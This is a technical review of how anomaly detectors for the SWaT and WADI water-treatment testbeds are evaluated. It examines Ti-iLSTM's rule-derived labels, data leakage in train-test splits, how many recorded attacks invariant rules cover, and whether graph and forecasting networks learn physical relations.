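Before training, Joshi and colleagues rescaled every signal to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that tank levels in the hundreds would not outweigh valve states of 1 or 2. They then used SMOTE to balance the two classes in the training data.

If LIT101 reads 600 mm in one anomalous row and 620 mm in a similar one, a synthetic row interpolated between them might have a reading of 612 mm, with the other nine signals also moved 60% of the way. This is reasonable for levels and flows. But if MV101 is closed in one row and open in the other, the synthetic row contains a valve position that no real row has. A synthetic row also has no preceding or following second, which is a problem for a network meant to learn from sequences.

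Joshi and colleagues then divided the training data into chunks of 1,000 rows. Within each chunk, a sliding window moves forward one row at a time. Each position gives one training example, made up of the rows in the window and the label of the last row. With a window of five rows, a chunk yields 996 examples. The network trains once on each chunk and keeps its weights for the next, so the computer holds only one chunk's windows in memory at a time. After every chunk, they measured the F1 on a validation set and stopped training when it no longer changed.

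### Scores on SWaT and WADI

On SWaT, the network and the rules disagreed on 450 of 29,991 windows.

| | Network raises an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules mark the row anomalous | 13,387 | 108 | 13,495 |
| Rules mark the row normal | 342 | 16,154 | 16,496 |

This gives a precision of 0.975, a recall of 0.992 and an F1 of 0.983. Joshi and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve of about 0.998, which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen anomalous window higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

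They then applied the network to WADI without retraining it, and it reached a precision of 0.974, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.957. Together with the published label counts, these figures imply about 153,000 correct alarms, 4,100 false ones and 9,800 missed rows.

The scores look less impressive next to those of a detector that always raises an alarm. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of anomalous rows, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

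| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rows that the rules mark anomalous | 45% | 60% |
| F1 of a detector that always raises an alarm | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| F1 of Ti-iLSTM | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The network is clearly better than this baseline, so it has learned to predict the labels. On the 2015 attack file, where 12% of the rows are annotated as attacks, the same baseline would have an F1 of only 0.22 against those annotations. The baseline F1 is therefore much higher on rule-derived labels than on attack annotations.

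Window length and network size had little effect. The F1 was 0.983, 0.981 and 0.982 with windows of 5, 10 and 20 rows, and increasing the number of units from 16 to 64 raised it by only 0.002. The alarm threshold mattered more. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the recall from 0.989 to 0.891, so the network had given about a tenth of the anomalous windows a probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

Joshi and colleagues chose an LSTM because actuators take time to affect sensors, and Adepu and Mathur's hand-written rule allows 12 seconds after MV101 should have opened. If such delays mattered for the labels, a window of 20 rows should work better than one of five, but window length made little difference. The labels probably depend only on the last few seconds, or even only on the last row. Joshi and colleagues did not report results for a one-row window, which would show whether the network's memory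 helps.

It is also unclear what carried over from SWaT to WADI. One WADI rule that Feng and colleagues tested switches a valve at a tank level of about 60, whereas SWaT's inlet valve opens at 500 mm. Joshi and colleagues write that they applied the same preprocessing to both plants. If that includes SWaT's averages, the WADI levels would lie far outside the network's training range, and changes in them would have little effect on its output. The alarms would then have to come mostly from the valve and flow inputs. If they recalculated the averages for WADI, that would have helped the network adapt somewhat to the new plant.

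### From a high score to a detected attack

The rule-derived label is a fixed function of the signals. A network that receives enough of those signals can approximate the function, and its F1 score measures how closely it does so. The three rules themselves would score 1.0, so no network could beat them, and being right where a rule is wrong lowers a network's score.

For the score to show that Ti-iLSTM detects attacks, four things would have to be true:

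1. *The network reproduces the labels on new data.* The WADI result supports this. The SWaT result depends on how Joshi and colleagues separated the test rows from the training rows.
2. *The labels mark real violations.* Many probably don't, such as those that the pump rule may produce while MV101 and P101 run together. From these labels, the network would learn to raise an alarm during ordinary operation.
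3. *Attacks cause the violations that the rules describe.* The rules cover one stage of six, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that real plants have more complex dependencies across stages. If an attacker opens MV101 while T101 is full and P101 is off, all three rules hold.
4. *The network's errors don't fall on the attacks.* On WADI, it missed about 9,800 rows that the rules had marked. All the recorded WADI attacks together last about 9,980 seconds. A network that missed nearly every attack could therefore have the same F1 of 0.957.

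Scoring the network against the attack annotations would avoid most of this chain. Both datasets have them, and SUTD's 2019 release of WADI labels each row as attack or no attack. Joshi and colleagues don't report this score, but their figures put an upper bound on it. The network raised an alarm on about 157,000 WADI rows, of which at most 9,980 can be attack rows, so its precision on attacks is at most about 6% and its F1 at most 0.12.

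On SWaT, the network raised an alarm on 46% of the rows, and the limit on its F1 depends on where those rows came from. If they contain the same share of attack rows as the 2015 attack file described in *DKD-KAN*, the F1 is at most 0.42. If they resemble the July 2019 release, in which iTrust attacked the plant during one hour out of four, it is at most 0.71. Both limits assume that the network caught every attack row.

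Such a low score would not by itself make the alarms wrong, because rule-derived labels and attack annotations mark different things. For the same reason, the F1 of 0.983 that Joshi and colleagues report for Ti-iLSTM isn't comparable with the scores they cite for earlier detectors, which are 0.88 for STAE-AD, an autoencoder by Macas and Wu, and 0.94 for an LSTM by Komol and colleagues. Those detectors had to find the recorded attacks, while Ti-iLSTM had to reproduce three rules. The comparison also favours Ti-iLSTM, because the paper's own literature table gives higher F1 scores of about 0.97 for Komol and colleagues and about 0.98 for a network by Bahadoripour and colleagues that combines sensor data with network traffic.

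### How the rows reached the test set

Sensor readings one second apart are nearly identical, so a model that has trained on the seconds just before and after a test row can get the row right by remembering its neighbours. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. A fair test therefore keeps whole stretches of time out of the training data.

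Joshi and colleagues describe a procedure that seems to allow this. They make a stratified 70:30 split, which keeps the ratio of normal to anomalous examples the same in both parts. They add SMOTE's synthetic rows to the training part, shuffle it, and only then divide it into chunks and windows. They shuffle because SMOTE appends its rows at the end, and the network would otherwise see all the real rows first.

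Shuffling the rows before building windows would cause two problems. Each window of ten "consecutive" rows would contain ten unrelated moments, so the network couldn't learn delays or transitions from it. And if training used a random 70% of the rows, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of a test row's two neighbours was in the training set.

Some published numbers fit this reading:

- The 29,991 test windows match the 30,000 rows in the label table, less the nine lost to a window of ten. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem to have separated the test rows before they cut the windows.
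- The nine rows without a window of their own are four normal ones and five anomalous ones. A shuffled table would typically begin with such a mixture. In a log in its original order, long runs of the same label are more likely.
- The labels are exactly 55% normal and 45% anomalous. Three rules applied to a continuous log would be unlikely to produce such a round ratio, so somebody may have sampled the rows to fit it.

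Scikit-learn, the software library that Joshi and colleagues used for the split, also shuffles the rows whenever its standard function makes a stratified split.

None of this is conclusive. Joshi and colleagues write in one place that the split preserves the ratio of normal to anomalous "sequences", which could mean that they cut the windows before splitting the data. The rows in each window would then be in the right order, but neighbouring ten-row windows share nine rows, and a random split would often put one window in the training data and its neighbour in the test data. Joshi and colleagues link to their code, which would show whether they cut the windows first.

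In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of splitting data can matter by training the same network on the same vibration data and changing only the split. The data came from a bearing that ran until it failed, and the network had to recognise how worn the bearing was.

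| Method of splitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Split rows at random, then cut windows | 21.7% |
| Cut overlapping windows, then split them at random | 99.9% |
| Split whole blocks of time, then cut windows within each block | 30.0% |

The 21.7% comes from a single run and is below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The 30% is an average over five runs that ranged from 20% to 60%. It is the only realistic figure of the three and is 70 points below the highest.

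Ti-iLSTM's score is hard to explain if the windows were scrambled, unless the network can predict most labels from the last row alone. This is possible because a single row shows whether the valve is open and whether water is flowing, and the stage 3 signals give some indication of whether P101 is running. Predicting from the last row would also explain why window length made no difference.

The bearing data are an extreme case. Shamim and colleagues had no measurements of wear, so they derived the classes from how far the test had progressed. Neighbouring windows therefore almost always share a class, and a network can do very well just by recognising when a window was recorded. The gap was smaller in other tests. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) tests networks trained to recognise locations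 in a mine from smartphone measurements of the magnetic field. Scores with random splitting were 0.14 higher than scores on phones absent from training, and 0.41 higher than scores on people absent from training. Part of these differences reflects real variation between phones and people. In an LSTM experiment in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), cutting the windows before splitting the data reduced the forecasting error by only 4.8% in one configuration.

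The main problem with Ti-iLSTM's scores is probably that they measure agreement with the rules, which would be true even with a clean split. Leakage may have raised the SWaT score somewhat, but a network with 1,745 parameters can't memorise tens of thousands of rows in detail, and the rule-derived labels do follow from the signals. Near-duplicates can't have inflated the WADI F1 of 0.957, because the training data contained no WADI rows.

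### What the network could add

One argument for the network is that it doesn't receive the pump signal, P101, so it can't simply compute the pump rule. It has to infer from other signals whether the pump is on, which could make it more than a copy of the rules. The table shows how well the pump's state can be inferred from stage 1 signals alone, using the flow rates from the MiniCPS simulation and the tolerances assumed in the worked example.

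| Inflow at FIT101 | Level at LIT101 | State of P101 | Label from the pump rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 m³/h | Rises by about 0.5 mm per second | Off | Normal |
| 2.55 m³/h | Almost constant | On | Anomalous |
| None | Falls by about 0.5 mm per second | On | Normal |
| None | Constant | Off, or on with a stuck sensor | Normal if off, anomalous if on |

The easiest anomalous label for the network to reproduce is the false one given when MV101 is open and P101 is on, because P101 must be on if the level stays constant during inflow. A constant level without inflow is harder to label, because it is normal when P101 is off but matches Adepu and Mathur's attack on T101 when P101 is on.

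To tell these apart, the network needs data from stage 3, because the level in T301 tends to rise when P101 sends water there. LIT301 is one of the network's inputs, and MV302 and DPIT301 indicate whether stage 3 is using water at the same time. The network could therefore learn the difference, but sensors rarely get stuck, so a network that always treated this case as normal would lose very little F1.

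If the network learned the difference, it would be harder to fool than the pump rule. The rule applies only while the pump is on, so an attacker who freezes LIT101 can evade it by also reporting P101 as off. A network that relies on LIT301 could still raise an alarm.

The network could also smooth out noise in the labels. When a level change is close to the tolerance, sensor noise can flip the label from one second to the next. A small network can't fit these random flips and will tend towards the label that is usually right in that situation. It would still learn systematic errors, such as false labels after every normal opening of MV101.

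Both benefits would appear as disagreements with the rules, and the F1 score counts every disagreement as an error. The 342 false alarms on SWaT could include real violations that the rules missed, and the 108 misses could include healthy rows that the rules wrongly marked as violations. There are only 450 of these cases, so an engineer could check them all against the plant's log.

### Tests that would show added value

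The most important missing comparison is between the network and the rules that labeled its training data. Joshi and colleagues could score both against the attack annotations on the same rows. If the network only matched the rules, a plant would be better off using the rules, because an operator can see which one was broken. An even fairer comparison would use a corrected set of rules, with a tank balance in place of the pump rule.

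For this test and any other, the training and test data should come from separate periods. Shamim and colleagues divide a recording into blocks of time, assign each block to training or testing, and cut windows only within a block. They then apply SMOTE to complete windows, so each synthetic example mixes two real sequences. For SWaT, a simpler option is to train on the earlier days and test on the later ones.

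Leaving one rule out would show whether the network has learned how stage 1 behaves or only three specific patterns. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on data from a gas pipeline testbed with 35 types of attack in seven categories. They trained three kinds of detector on all categories except one, then measured how many attacks from the missing category each detector found. Recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3% for a bidirectional LSTM on malicious commands that change a device's state, and from 97.8% to 2.2% for a random forest on commands that change the controller's parameters.

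Both of these models still found nearly all the attacks that used malicious function codes. Three other attacks replaced the pressure reading with random values. When Kus and colleagues left these three out of training one at a time, the detectors had trouble only with the one that kept the pressure mostly within the normal range. The others sent values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹. The trouble with in-range values is discouraging for Ti-iLSTM, which is meant to detect violations in which every reading looks normal.

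In the same way, Joshi and colleagues could train Ti-iLSTM without the valve rule, then test whether it raises an alarm when MV101 is open and no water flows. They would have to remove from the training data the rows that break only this rule, because labelling them normal would teach the network to ignore them. They could also train a network on only the pump rule, as Kus and colleagues trained detectors on a single category, to see how much the rules have in common.

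Finally, the attacks should be scored one by one. *SoK* counts an attack as detected if at least one alarm occurs during it, which would be too generous for Ti-iLSTM. If Ti-iLSTM raises an alarm on 46% of all rows, almost any ten-minute attack will contain an alarm by coincidence. A better measure compares the share of time under alarm during each attack with the share during attack-free operation in the same plant states. Attacks that break none of the three rules matter most, because an alarm rate above the usual level during them could not come from the rules alone.

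## Which recorded SWaT attacks break the rules

A rule check can detect only attacks that break a rule, so its detection rate is limited by coverage, the share of recorded attacks that do. Published coverage figures for SWaT range from a third of the attacks to more than 90%, partly because researchers use different rules and partly because they disagree on how much of an attack has to break a rule before it counts.

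Nijsse and colleagues report that mined rules flagged 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks, so the rules missed at least 20. They add that attacks escape such rules if they hit stages without meters or change the process by no more than its normal noise. Geumhwan Cho examined the failures attack by attack in *Attack-Level Failure Analysis of Invariant-Rule-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), which appeared in the journal *Mathematics*.

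Other counts are much higher. The largest rule set that Feng and colleagues mined detected 33 of the 36 SWaT attacks by their lenient count. *InvarLLM* (2024), which uses a language model to help extract physical rules, reports 29 true positives on SWaT and 13 on WADI, with no false positives. If each true positive is a whole attack, as the small numbers suggest, its rules detected about 80% of the 36 SWaT attacks.

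### Five rules and nine rules

The most transparent count of attacks that break the rules comes from Nijsse and colleagues, who audited the flow rules and tank balances they had fitted to normal data. They checked every row (one per five seconds) against each rule and counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its rows broke at least one rule. To measure false alarms, they ran the same check on 60,000 rows of normal operation, or about 83 hours.

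| | SWaT, five rules | SWaT, nine rules | WADI, seven rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rules / tank balances | 3 / 2 | 6 / 3 | 7 / 0 |
| Attacks covered | 12 of 35 (34%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Attack rows covered | 1,137 of 10,931 (10%) | 8,991 of 10,931 (82%) | 395 of 1,996 (20%) |
| Normal rows that break a rule | 0.21% | 0.36% | 0.14% |

The audit uses the December 2015 recording. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* now lists SWaT recordings up to March 2026, but most published coverage figures refer to the 2015 recording.

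Going from five rules to nine adds eight attacks, yet the share of covered rows rises from 10% to 82%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the ten-hour attack on the filtration stage. At one row per five seconds, ten hours are about 7,200 rows, two thirds of all the attack rows in the recording. Leaving that attack out gives a very different picture:

| Without the ten-hour attack | Five rules | Nine rules |
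|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 34 (56%) |
| Attack rows covered | 1,137 of about 3,730 (30%) | About 1,790 of 3,730 (48%) |

The nine rules are still better, but they cover about half of the remaining attack time, compared with four fifths of the total. Nijsse and colleagues loosened their settings only after the five rules had missed the ten-hour attack, so operators of a new plant could not count on a similar improvement.

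The row figures seem to include every row of a covered attack, even rows that don't break a rule. On WADI, for example, the three covered attacks have 395 rows in total, or about 11 minutes each, which is close to the average attack length there. The 82% therefore isn't the share of attack time during which an alarm would sound.

### How the ten-hour attack became visible

Nijsse and colleagues describe the long attack as a drain through the ultrafiltration backwash. They number it segment 21 in their own count of 35, which is not the attack 21 that froze LIT101. The five rules include balances for single tanks, and the attack breaks none of them. The nine rules add a balance for LIT401, the level of the tank that collects the filtered water, and this balance is broken in 89% of the attack's rows.

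The reason the balance fails for so long is less clear. The fitted rule may treat the tank's outflow, which hardly varies in normal operation, as a constant. If the attack cuts off the tank's inflow until the pump downstream stops, no water enters or leaves and the level stays the same. The rule would still subtract the usual outflow and predict a falling level, so every row would violate it until the pump restarts.

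If this is what happened, the alarm is useful because the plant has stopped working normally. But a planned shutdown of reverse osmosis would also set it off. A rule that included the outflow meter's reading would hold in both situations, and the attack might then be hard to detect from this tank's balance.

### How little it takes to count as covered

Short attacks need few violating rows to reach the 1% threshold. A 12-minute attack has 144 rows at this sampling rate, so two violating rows, or ten seconds of data, are enough. If an attack lasts less than 500 seconds, one row is enough.

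Some attacks could count as covered by chance, because the nine rules also mark 0.36% of normal rows. If those marks were scattered at random, a stretch of 90 normal rows, or seven and a half minutes, would contain at least one with a probability of 28%. An attack of that length that had no effect would have the same chance of counting as covered. With the five rules, the probability would be 17%. In practice the marks probably come in clusters, which would lower both probabilities, but a few of the 20 covered attacks may still be covered only by chance.

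This matters less for screening batches of training data, which is the task Nijsse and colleagues chose the threshold for. For a live alarm, it would be more informative to report how long after each attack starts the first violation occurs, and whether it lasts for several rows.

High counts also call for caution because *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* found that 18 of iTrust's 41 attacks had no observable influence on the process. The shorter list of 36 probably omits five of these 18, which would leave 23 attacks with an observable effect. The nine rules cover 20 attacks, which is close to 23, but 33 of 36 is well above it. Either the larger rule sets detect effects that the other analysis missed, or some of their detections are alarms that happened to fall inside an attack.

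### Two attacks that the rules cover

In Attack 34, the standby pump P102 took over from P101. This breaks the fitted rule, which predicts the flow at FIT201 from the state of P101 alone. Once the flow recovers, the residual equals the pump's full nominal flow, far outside any sensible tolerance. The rule detects the attack only because it omits P102. The attack did little harm, since water kept flowing to the next stage.

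Attack 16 is a physical-response violation. The LIT301 reading fell by 1 mm per second, or 5 mm per row, while tank T301 was filling, so the residual is more than 5 mm in each row. The attack is also dangerous because a reading that falls to Low makes the stage 1 controller send more water to a tank that is already filling.

The balance covers this attack partly because the reported level changed so quickly. Abdelaty and colleagues describe another SWaT attack in which the reported level fell at half that speed, which would be only 2.5 mm per row. With a tolerance of 3 mm, that attack would break the rule only if the flows were raising the true level by more than 0.5 mm per row at the same time.

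### Stage 1 attacks and the Ti-iLSTM rules

None of the fitted rules exactly matches the three rules used to label Ti-iLSTM's training data. Those three require the LIT101 reading to change while P101 runs, water to flow at FIT101 while MV101 is open, and a sensor to respond when an actuator linked to it switches. Joshi and colleagues do not report which attacks break these three rules.

The table therefore applies the rules to five of the attacks on stage 1. Its entries are inferred from the published descriptions of the attacks and the flow rates in the MiniCPS simulation, not measured on the recording. The last column adds a tank balance that accumulates its error over several minutes.

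| Attack | Pump rule | Valve rule | Freeze rule | Tank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: MV101 opened for 15 minutes to overflow T101 | Cannot tell | Would not fire after the first seconds | Cannot tell | Would fire only once the tank overflows |
| 21: LIT101 fixed at 700 mm for 12 minutes while the tank fills | Would not fire | Would not fire | Cannot tell | Would fire |
| 30: LIT101 fixed at 700 mm for 20 minutes while P101 drains the tank | Would fire | Would not fire | Cannot tell | Would fire |
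| 34: P101 turned off, P102 takes over | Would not fire | Would not fire | Cannot tell | Would not fire |
| 35: P101 and P102 both turned off | Would not fire | Would not fire | Cannot tell | Would not fire |

Only attack 30 clearly breaks one of the three rules, the pump rule, because the pump is on and the level reading doesn't move. Attack 21 freezes the same sensor at the same value, but Goh and colleagues report that the attackers shut off P101 during what appears to be this attack. The pump rule then doesn't apply, although the tank is heading for an overflow. With P101 off and the inlet open, the true level would rise by about 340 mm in 12 minutes, so a tank balance would easily detect the false reading.

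Attack 1 is the overflow through the inlet valve. The valve rule holds as soon as water reaches the meter, because an open valve should give flow. The verdict on the pump rule depends on whether P101 was running, and so does the danger:

- **P101 off:** the level rises by about 425 mm in 15 minutes, which can overflow a tank that is nearly full. The pump rule doesn't apply.
- **P101 on:** inflow and outflow nearly cancel, and the level rises by only about 17 mm. The pump rule can fire because the level is almost constant.

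The rule would therefore raise an alarm when the tank is in little danger but not when it is about to overflow. An alarm in the second case would not be evidence of an attack either, because the valve is open while the pump runs for much of normal operation.

The freeze rule's verdict is uncertain in every row because the rule responds to ordinary conditions around the switch. When P102 replaces P101 in attack 34, the level keeps falling if MV101 is closed and stays almost constant if it is open, so the rule can fire only with the valve open. In attack 35, nothing leaves the tank, so the level rises if MV101 is open and stays constant if it is closed, and the rule can fire only with the valve closed. For attacks 21 and 30, the verdict depends on whether the attackers froze the reading before or after they switched the pump, and on whether the reading jumped to 700 mm at that moment.

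Some attacks on other stages also affect stage 1. In one described by Goh and colleagues, the attackers raised the LIT301 reading to 1,100 mm. At that reading, the stage 1 controller would treat T301 as full and stop P101, as programmed. In the stage 1 signals, this looks like a normal stop, and only a rule about T301 could reveal the false level.

### Why rules miss attacks

Nobody can write or fit a balance for a flow that no meter measures. In a separate test, Nijsse and colleagues multiplied the flows in batches of normal data by 1.3 and left the tank levels unchanged. The check rejected every such batch on SWaT but accepted 23.5% of them on WADI because some balances are missing there.

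Nijsse and colleagues also left SWaT's drifting chemical analysers out of the fitting, so an attacker who falsifies a pH or conductivity reading cannot break any of the nine rules directly. The rules can reveal the attack only if the false reading leads to a change in a flow or a level.

An attack that changes nothing in the physical process breaks no relation between sensors and actuators. Examples are commands that set a valve or pump to the state it is already in and, presumably, most of the 18 attacks without observable influence. These attacks are the least worrying to miss, because the plant is still working as intended. Operators would still want to know that someone had gained access, but they would have to learn it from the network or the controllers rather than from process measurements.

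A rule's tolerance has to allow for normal variation, so small falsifications can stay within it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) describe attackers who follow the expected behaviour closely and inject just enough false information at each time step to reach their goal. They therefore study how far physics-based detection can limit the damage from such attacks, which is more useful than asking whether it detects them at all.

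Even a crude attack can stay within the tolerance if the rule checks one short step at a time. If the LIT101 reading is frozen while only P101 is running, the true level falls by 2.27 mm every five seconds, so the residual is 2.27 mm in every row. The tolerance depends on how well the fitted balance explains the normal changes in level. With the MiniCPS simulation's flow rates, normally distributed errors and Nijsse and colleagues' formula, the balance would have to explain about 94% of the variation for the tolerance to fall below 2.27 mm. Their settings accept balances that explain as little as 60%, or 40% for the larger set, and at 60% the tolerance would be more than 5 mm.

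If the fit is that loose, the frozen reading breaks the rule only where it begins or ends with a jump. The rows in between pass, even if the tank empties. Adding up the residuals over several minutes would avoid this, but it would also add up the flow meters' errors.

In attacks 1 and 35, the attackers break the control logic by changing the state of an actuator, but the water responds as it should. With both pumps off in attack 35, FIT201 correctly reads zero, and the level of T101 follows its inflow. The flow rule and the tank balance hold, although the plant has stopped supplying stage 3. *A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed* notes that this attack could disrupt the plant through many cascading effects, and that an earlier neural network detector missed it as well.

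The fitted rules can miss the more harmful of two similar attacks. Attack 34 breaks a fitted rule even though the standby pump keeps the water flowing, while attack 35, which disables both pumps and stops the supply, breaks none. Adepu and Mathur's control-logic rule, which requires P101 or P102 to be on when LIT301 is at or below 800 mm, would raise an alarm in attack 35, but only once T301 had drained to that level.

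The lack of control-logic rules could explain many of the misses. Zhou and colleagues found that 19 of the 36 attacks change an actuator's state. Some of these also disturb a physical relation, as attack 34 does with the incomplete rule, but none of the nine fitted rules covers what the control program should have commanded. Adding control-logic rules seems the most direct way to raise coverage, and anyone who knows the plant's set points can write them without attack data.

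### Forgeries that satisfy the rules

The recorded attackers mostly falsified only one or two signals. A consistent forgery also changes the other signals, so that the false data still satisfy the relations the detector checks. Nijsse and colleagues tested consistent forgeries on training data that ten plants contribute to a shared detector.

In each of 20 runs, three of the ten plants were malicious, giving 60 bad batches. Each malicious plant replaced a quarter of its normal data with recorded attacks and presented them as normal, so that the shared detector would learn to accept them. The forger knew all the rules and tolerances and adjusted the sensor readings as little as possible until the batch satisfied them, but did not change the pump or valve states.

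The table shows how many malicious batches passed. It includes BATADAL, a simulated water network for a town with seven tanks.

| Rules | Passed before adjustment | Passed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, five rules | 24 of 60 (40%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| SWaT, nine rules | 3 of 60 (5%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| WADI, seven rules | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| BATADAL, ten rules | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The nine rules rejected nearly all the replayed attacks at first, but 63% of the batches passed once the forger had adjusted them. In one example, 23% of the rows broke a rule before adjustment and 0.68% after, compared with 0.39% in an honest batch. That remaining difference is too small for a threshold to separate forged batches from honest ones. When Nijsse and colleagues tightened the limit on rule-breaking rows from 1% to 0.5%, they rejected the data of one honest plant. At 2% or more, nearly every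 adjusted batch passed.

The forger had to adjust the replayed attacks to satisfy the rules, which distorted them, so the shared detector learned less from them. This alone removed about 55% of the damage on average across five ways of combining the plants' contributions. With the nine rules, rejecting the batches that could not be repaired raised the total to 78%. With the five rules, rejecting batches added no significant protection beyond the adjustment.

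The 63% is a result for a check on training data and does not say how often a forger would escape a live alarm. The difference could go either way:

- A plant's batch covers about six and a half hours, and the 1% limit allows 47 violating rows in it, or nearly four minutes. A live alarm that reacted to a few violating rows in a row might catch some of the forgeries that passed.
- The forger in the test worked on a finished recording and could alter hours of data at once. An attacker on a running plant has to falsify readings as they arrive, often from several controllers, while the real process keeps changing.
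- A live attacker might not need to replay a whole recorded attack. If one false level is enough for the purpose, fewer readings have to agree with each other.

Genuine data in the wrong place are even harder to reject because they contain no false relations. A recording of a healthy plant, played back while the real tank drains, satisfies every tank balance and flow rule. Nijsse and colleagues conclude that detecting such data requires cryptographic proof of where the readings came from.

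## Whether detectors without hand-written rules learn the relations

Most researchers who work with the SWaT data write no rules. They train a model on the attack-free days so that it learns how pumps, valves, flows and levels normally relate. A model that learned this well could detect some of the attacks that rules miss, because it could check relations that no engineer wrote down. However, these models raise an alarm whenever new data fit their predictions badly, which can happen because a relation is broken or because a signal has a value that never occurred in training. A detector that only flags unfamiliar values can score well on SWaT without having learned any cause and effect.

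### Reconstruction and forecasting

A reconstruction model, such as the autoencoder that Nijsse and colleagues use, compresses a stretch of readings and rebuilds it. A forecasting model predicts the next readings from the previous ones. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used a forecasting network that slides small filters along the time axis, and found 31 of the 36 attacks. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) compared this network with simpler models, scoring each model against each row's attack label.

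| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting network (2018) | 0.968 | 0.791 | 0.871 |
| Autoencoder | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.844 |
| PCA, one row at a time | 0.885 | 0.759 | 0.817 |
| PCA, seven rows at a time | 0.920 | 0.841 | 0.879 |

The best of the four is principal component analysis (PCA), which is not a neural network. It describes the data with a limited number of linear combinations of the signals and rebuilds each row from them. Kravchik and Shabtai were surprised by how well PCA did, and they suspect that many of the relations in SWaT are linear. The two standard residuals are indeed linear formulas. The flow rule needs only one row, but the tank balance compares the level at two moments, so PCA can represent it only when given several rows together. The F1 score rose from 0.817 with one row to 0.831 with two and 0.879 with seven, which cover 35 seconds.

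That pattern would be expected from a model that had learned the tank balances, but it isn't proof. On BATADAL, the simulated town network, the F1 fell from 0.875 with one row to 0.600 with seven. A violation of the tank balance can also be small compared with the signal's normal range. With the MiniCPS simulation's flow rates, a LIT101 reading that freezes while P101 empties the tank is only 16 mm wrong after 35 seconds, and the signal normally ranges over hundreds of millimetres.

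A forecasting network can also predict a tank level well without using the pump at all. The level changes so slowly that repeating its value from a second earlier gives an error of less than half a millimetre at those flow rates. Kravchik and Shabtai had this problem when they modelled each signal separately. The network relied on the signal's recent past and mainly detected abrupt changes. Predicting further ahead found more attacks but also caused more false alarms. When they modelled the signals of one or several related controllers together, the network picked up dependencies between them and detected attacks more completely.

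An alarm alone doesn't show whether a detector learned a relation between signals or reacted to unusual values. In the first SWaT attack, which forced MV101 open, the forecasting network flagged MV101, FIT101, LIT101 and P101. It may have learned that water shouldn't flow into a full tank, or it may have reacted to the tank's level, which was abnormally high regardless of the valve's position. On BATADAL, the attackers hid some of their effects by replaying earlier readings, but the autoencoder still found all seven attacks through related signals that they had not replaced. Those signals could have broken a relation or just had unusual values.

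Kravchik and Shabtai also point out a limit on every model trained on historian data. A PLC completes a scan in milliseconds, but the SWaT historian stores one row per second. An attack and its first consequences can therefore appear in the same row, with no record of which happened first.

### A graph network and its attention weights

A graph network represents each signal as a node and calculates how strongly each node should influence the others. The model in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* uses ten-second averages and processes about a minute of data at a time. It summarises each signal's recent values in 128 numbers, compares the summaries, and keeps the six strongest influences on each signal. It combines these influences with the signal's own summary to calculate the value the signal should have. The anomaly score is the average error across all signals.

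The paper compares the model with older designs on the 2015 recording. The false alarm rate is the share of normal time during which a model raises an alarm.

| Model | F1 | False alarm rate | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 0.29 | 82.9% | 26 |
| Support vector machine | 0.24 | 86.0% | 33 |
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.3% | 5 |
| Graph network, simplified | 0.74 | 0.2% | 11 |
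| Graph network, full | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 |

The first two models detected most attacks only because they raised alarms almost constantly. Among the others, the graph network detected three times as many attacks as the autoencoder, although its F1 score was only 0.05 higher.

The researchers then changed the alarm to respond to sudden increases in the score, and set the threshold to allow false alarms in about 0.1% of normal time. The network found 20 attacks, but its F1 fell to 0.03 because a single alarm at the start of an attack leaves the remaining rows unmarked. Random alarms at the same rate would hit only about three attacks, so chance explains few of these detections.

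Even so, the network missed one of the clearest physical-response violations in the recording. In attack 3, the attackers raised the LIT101 reading by 1 mm per second for more than six minutes. According to the MiniCPS simulation, the level can't rise faster than about 0.47 mm per second, even with the inlet open and the pump off. After one minute, the reading is at least 30 mm too high, which a tank balance would detect if it added up its error over that minute. The network may have missed the attack because it can predict a steadily rising level from the signal's own past, and because an error in one signal counts for only a small part of an average over all of them.

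The attention weights, which measure the influences between signals, give another way to examine what the network learned. The researchers compared them with published maps of cause and effect in SWaT. For 15 of the 20 attacks that set off an alarm, the alarm identified a component that the attackers had targeted or directly affected. In 12 cases, the strongest influences were at least partly consistent with known causes. The standard was lenient, since an influence could count as partly correct even if it ran in the wrong direction. In attack 2, the attackers turned on the standby pump P102, and the alarm identified a flow meter in stage 6 and two valves in stage 3. The researchers still counted the causal explanation as correct because P102 appeared among the influences.

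### Giving the model the plant's layout

The same paper reports the effect of giving the network a simple map of the plant, which connects signals within a stage and adds a few links between neighbouring stages. The map removed the strong influences that had often appeared between pumps or valves that behave alike but are far apart. This made explanations easier to follow but did not necessarily improve detection, because the map can also remove genuine long-range effects. For example, an attack on the pressure sensor DPIT301 in stage 3 disturbs the pumps in stage 6.

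PCGAT, a related network described in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, uses separate graphs for the physical process and the controllers. Its developers argue that attention weights learned only from data do not necessarily match physical causes, and that connecting every sensor to every other sensor is unrealistic.

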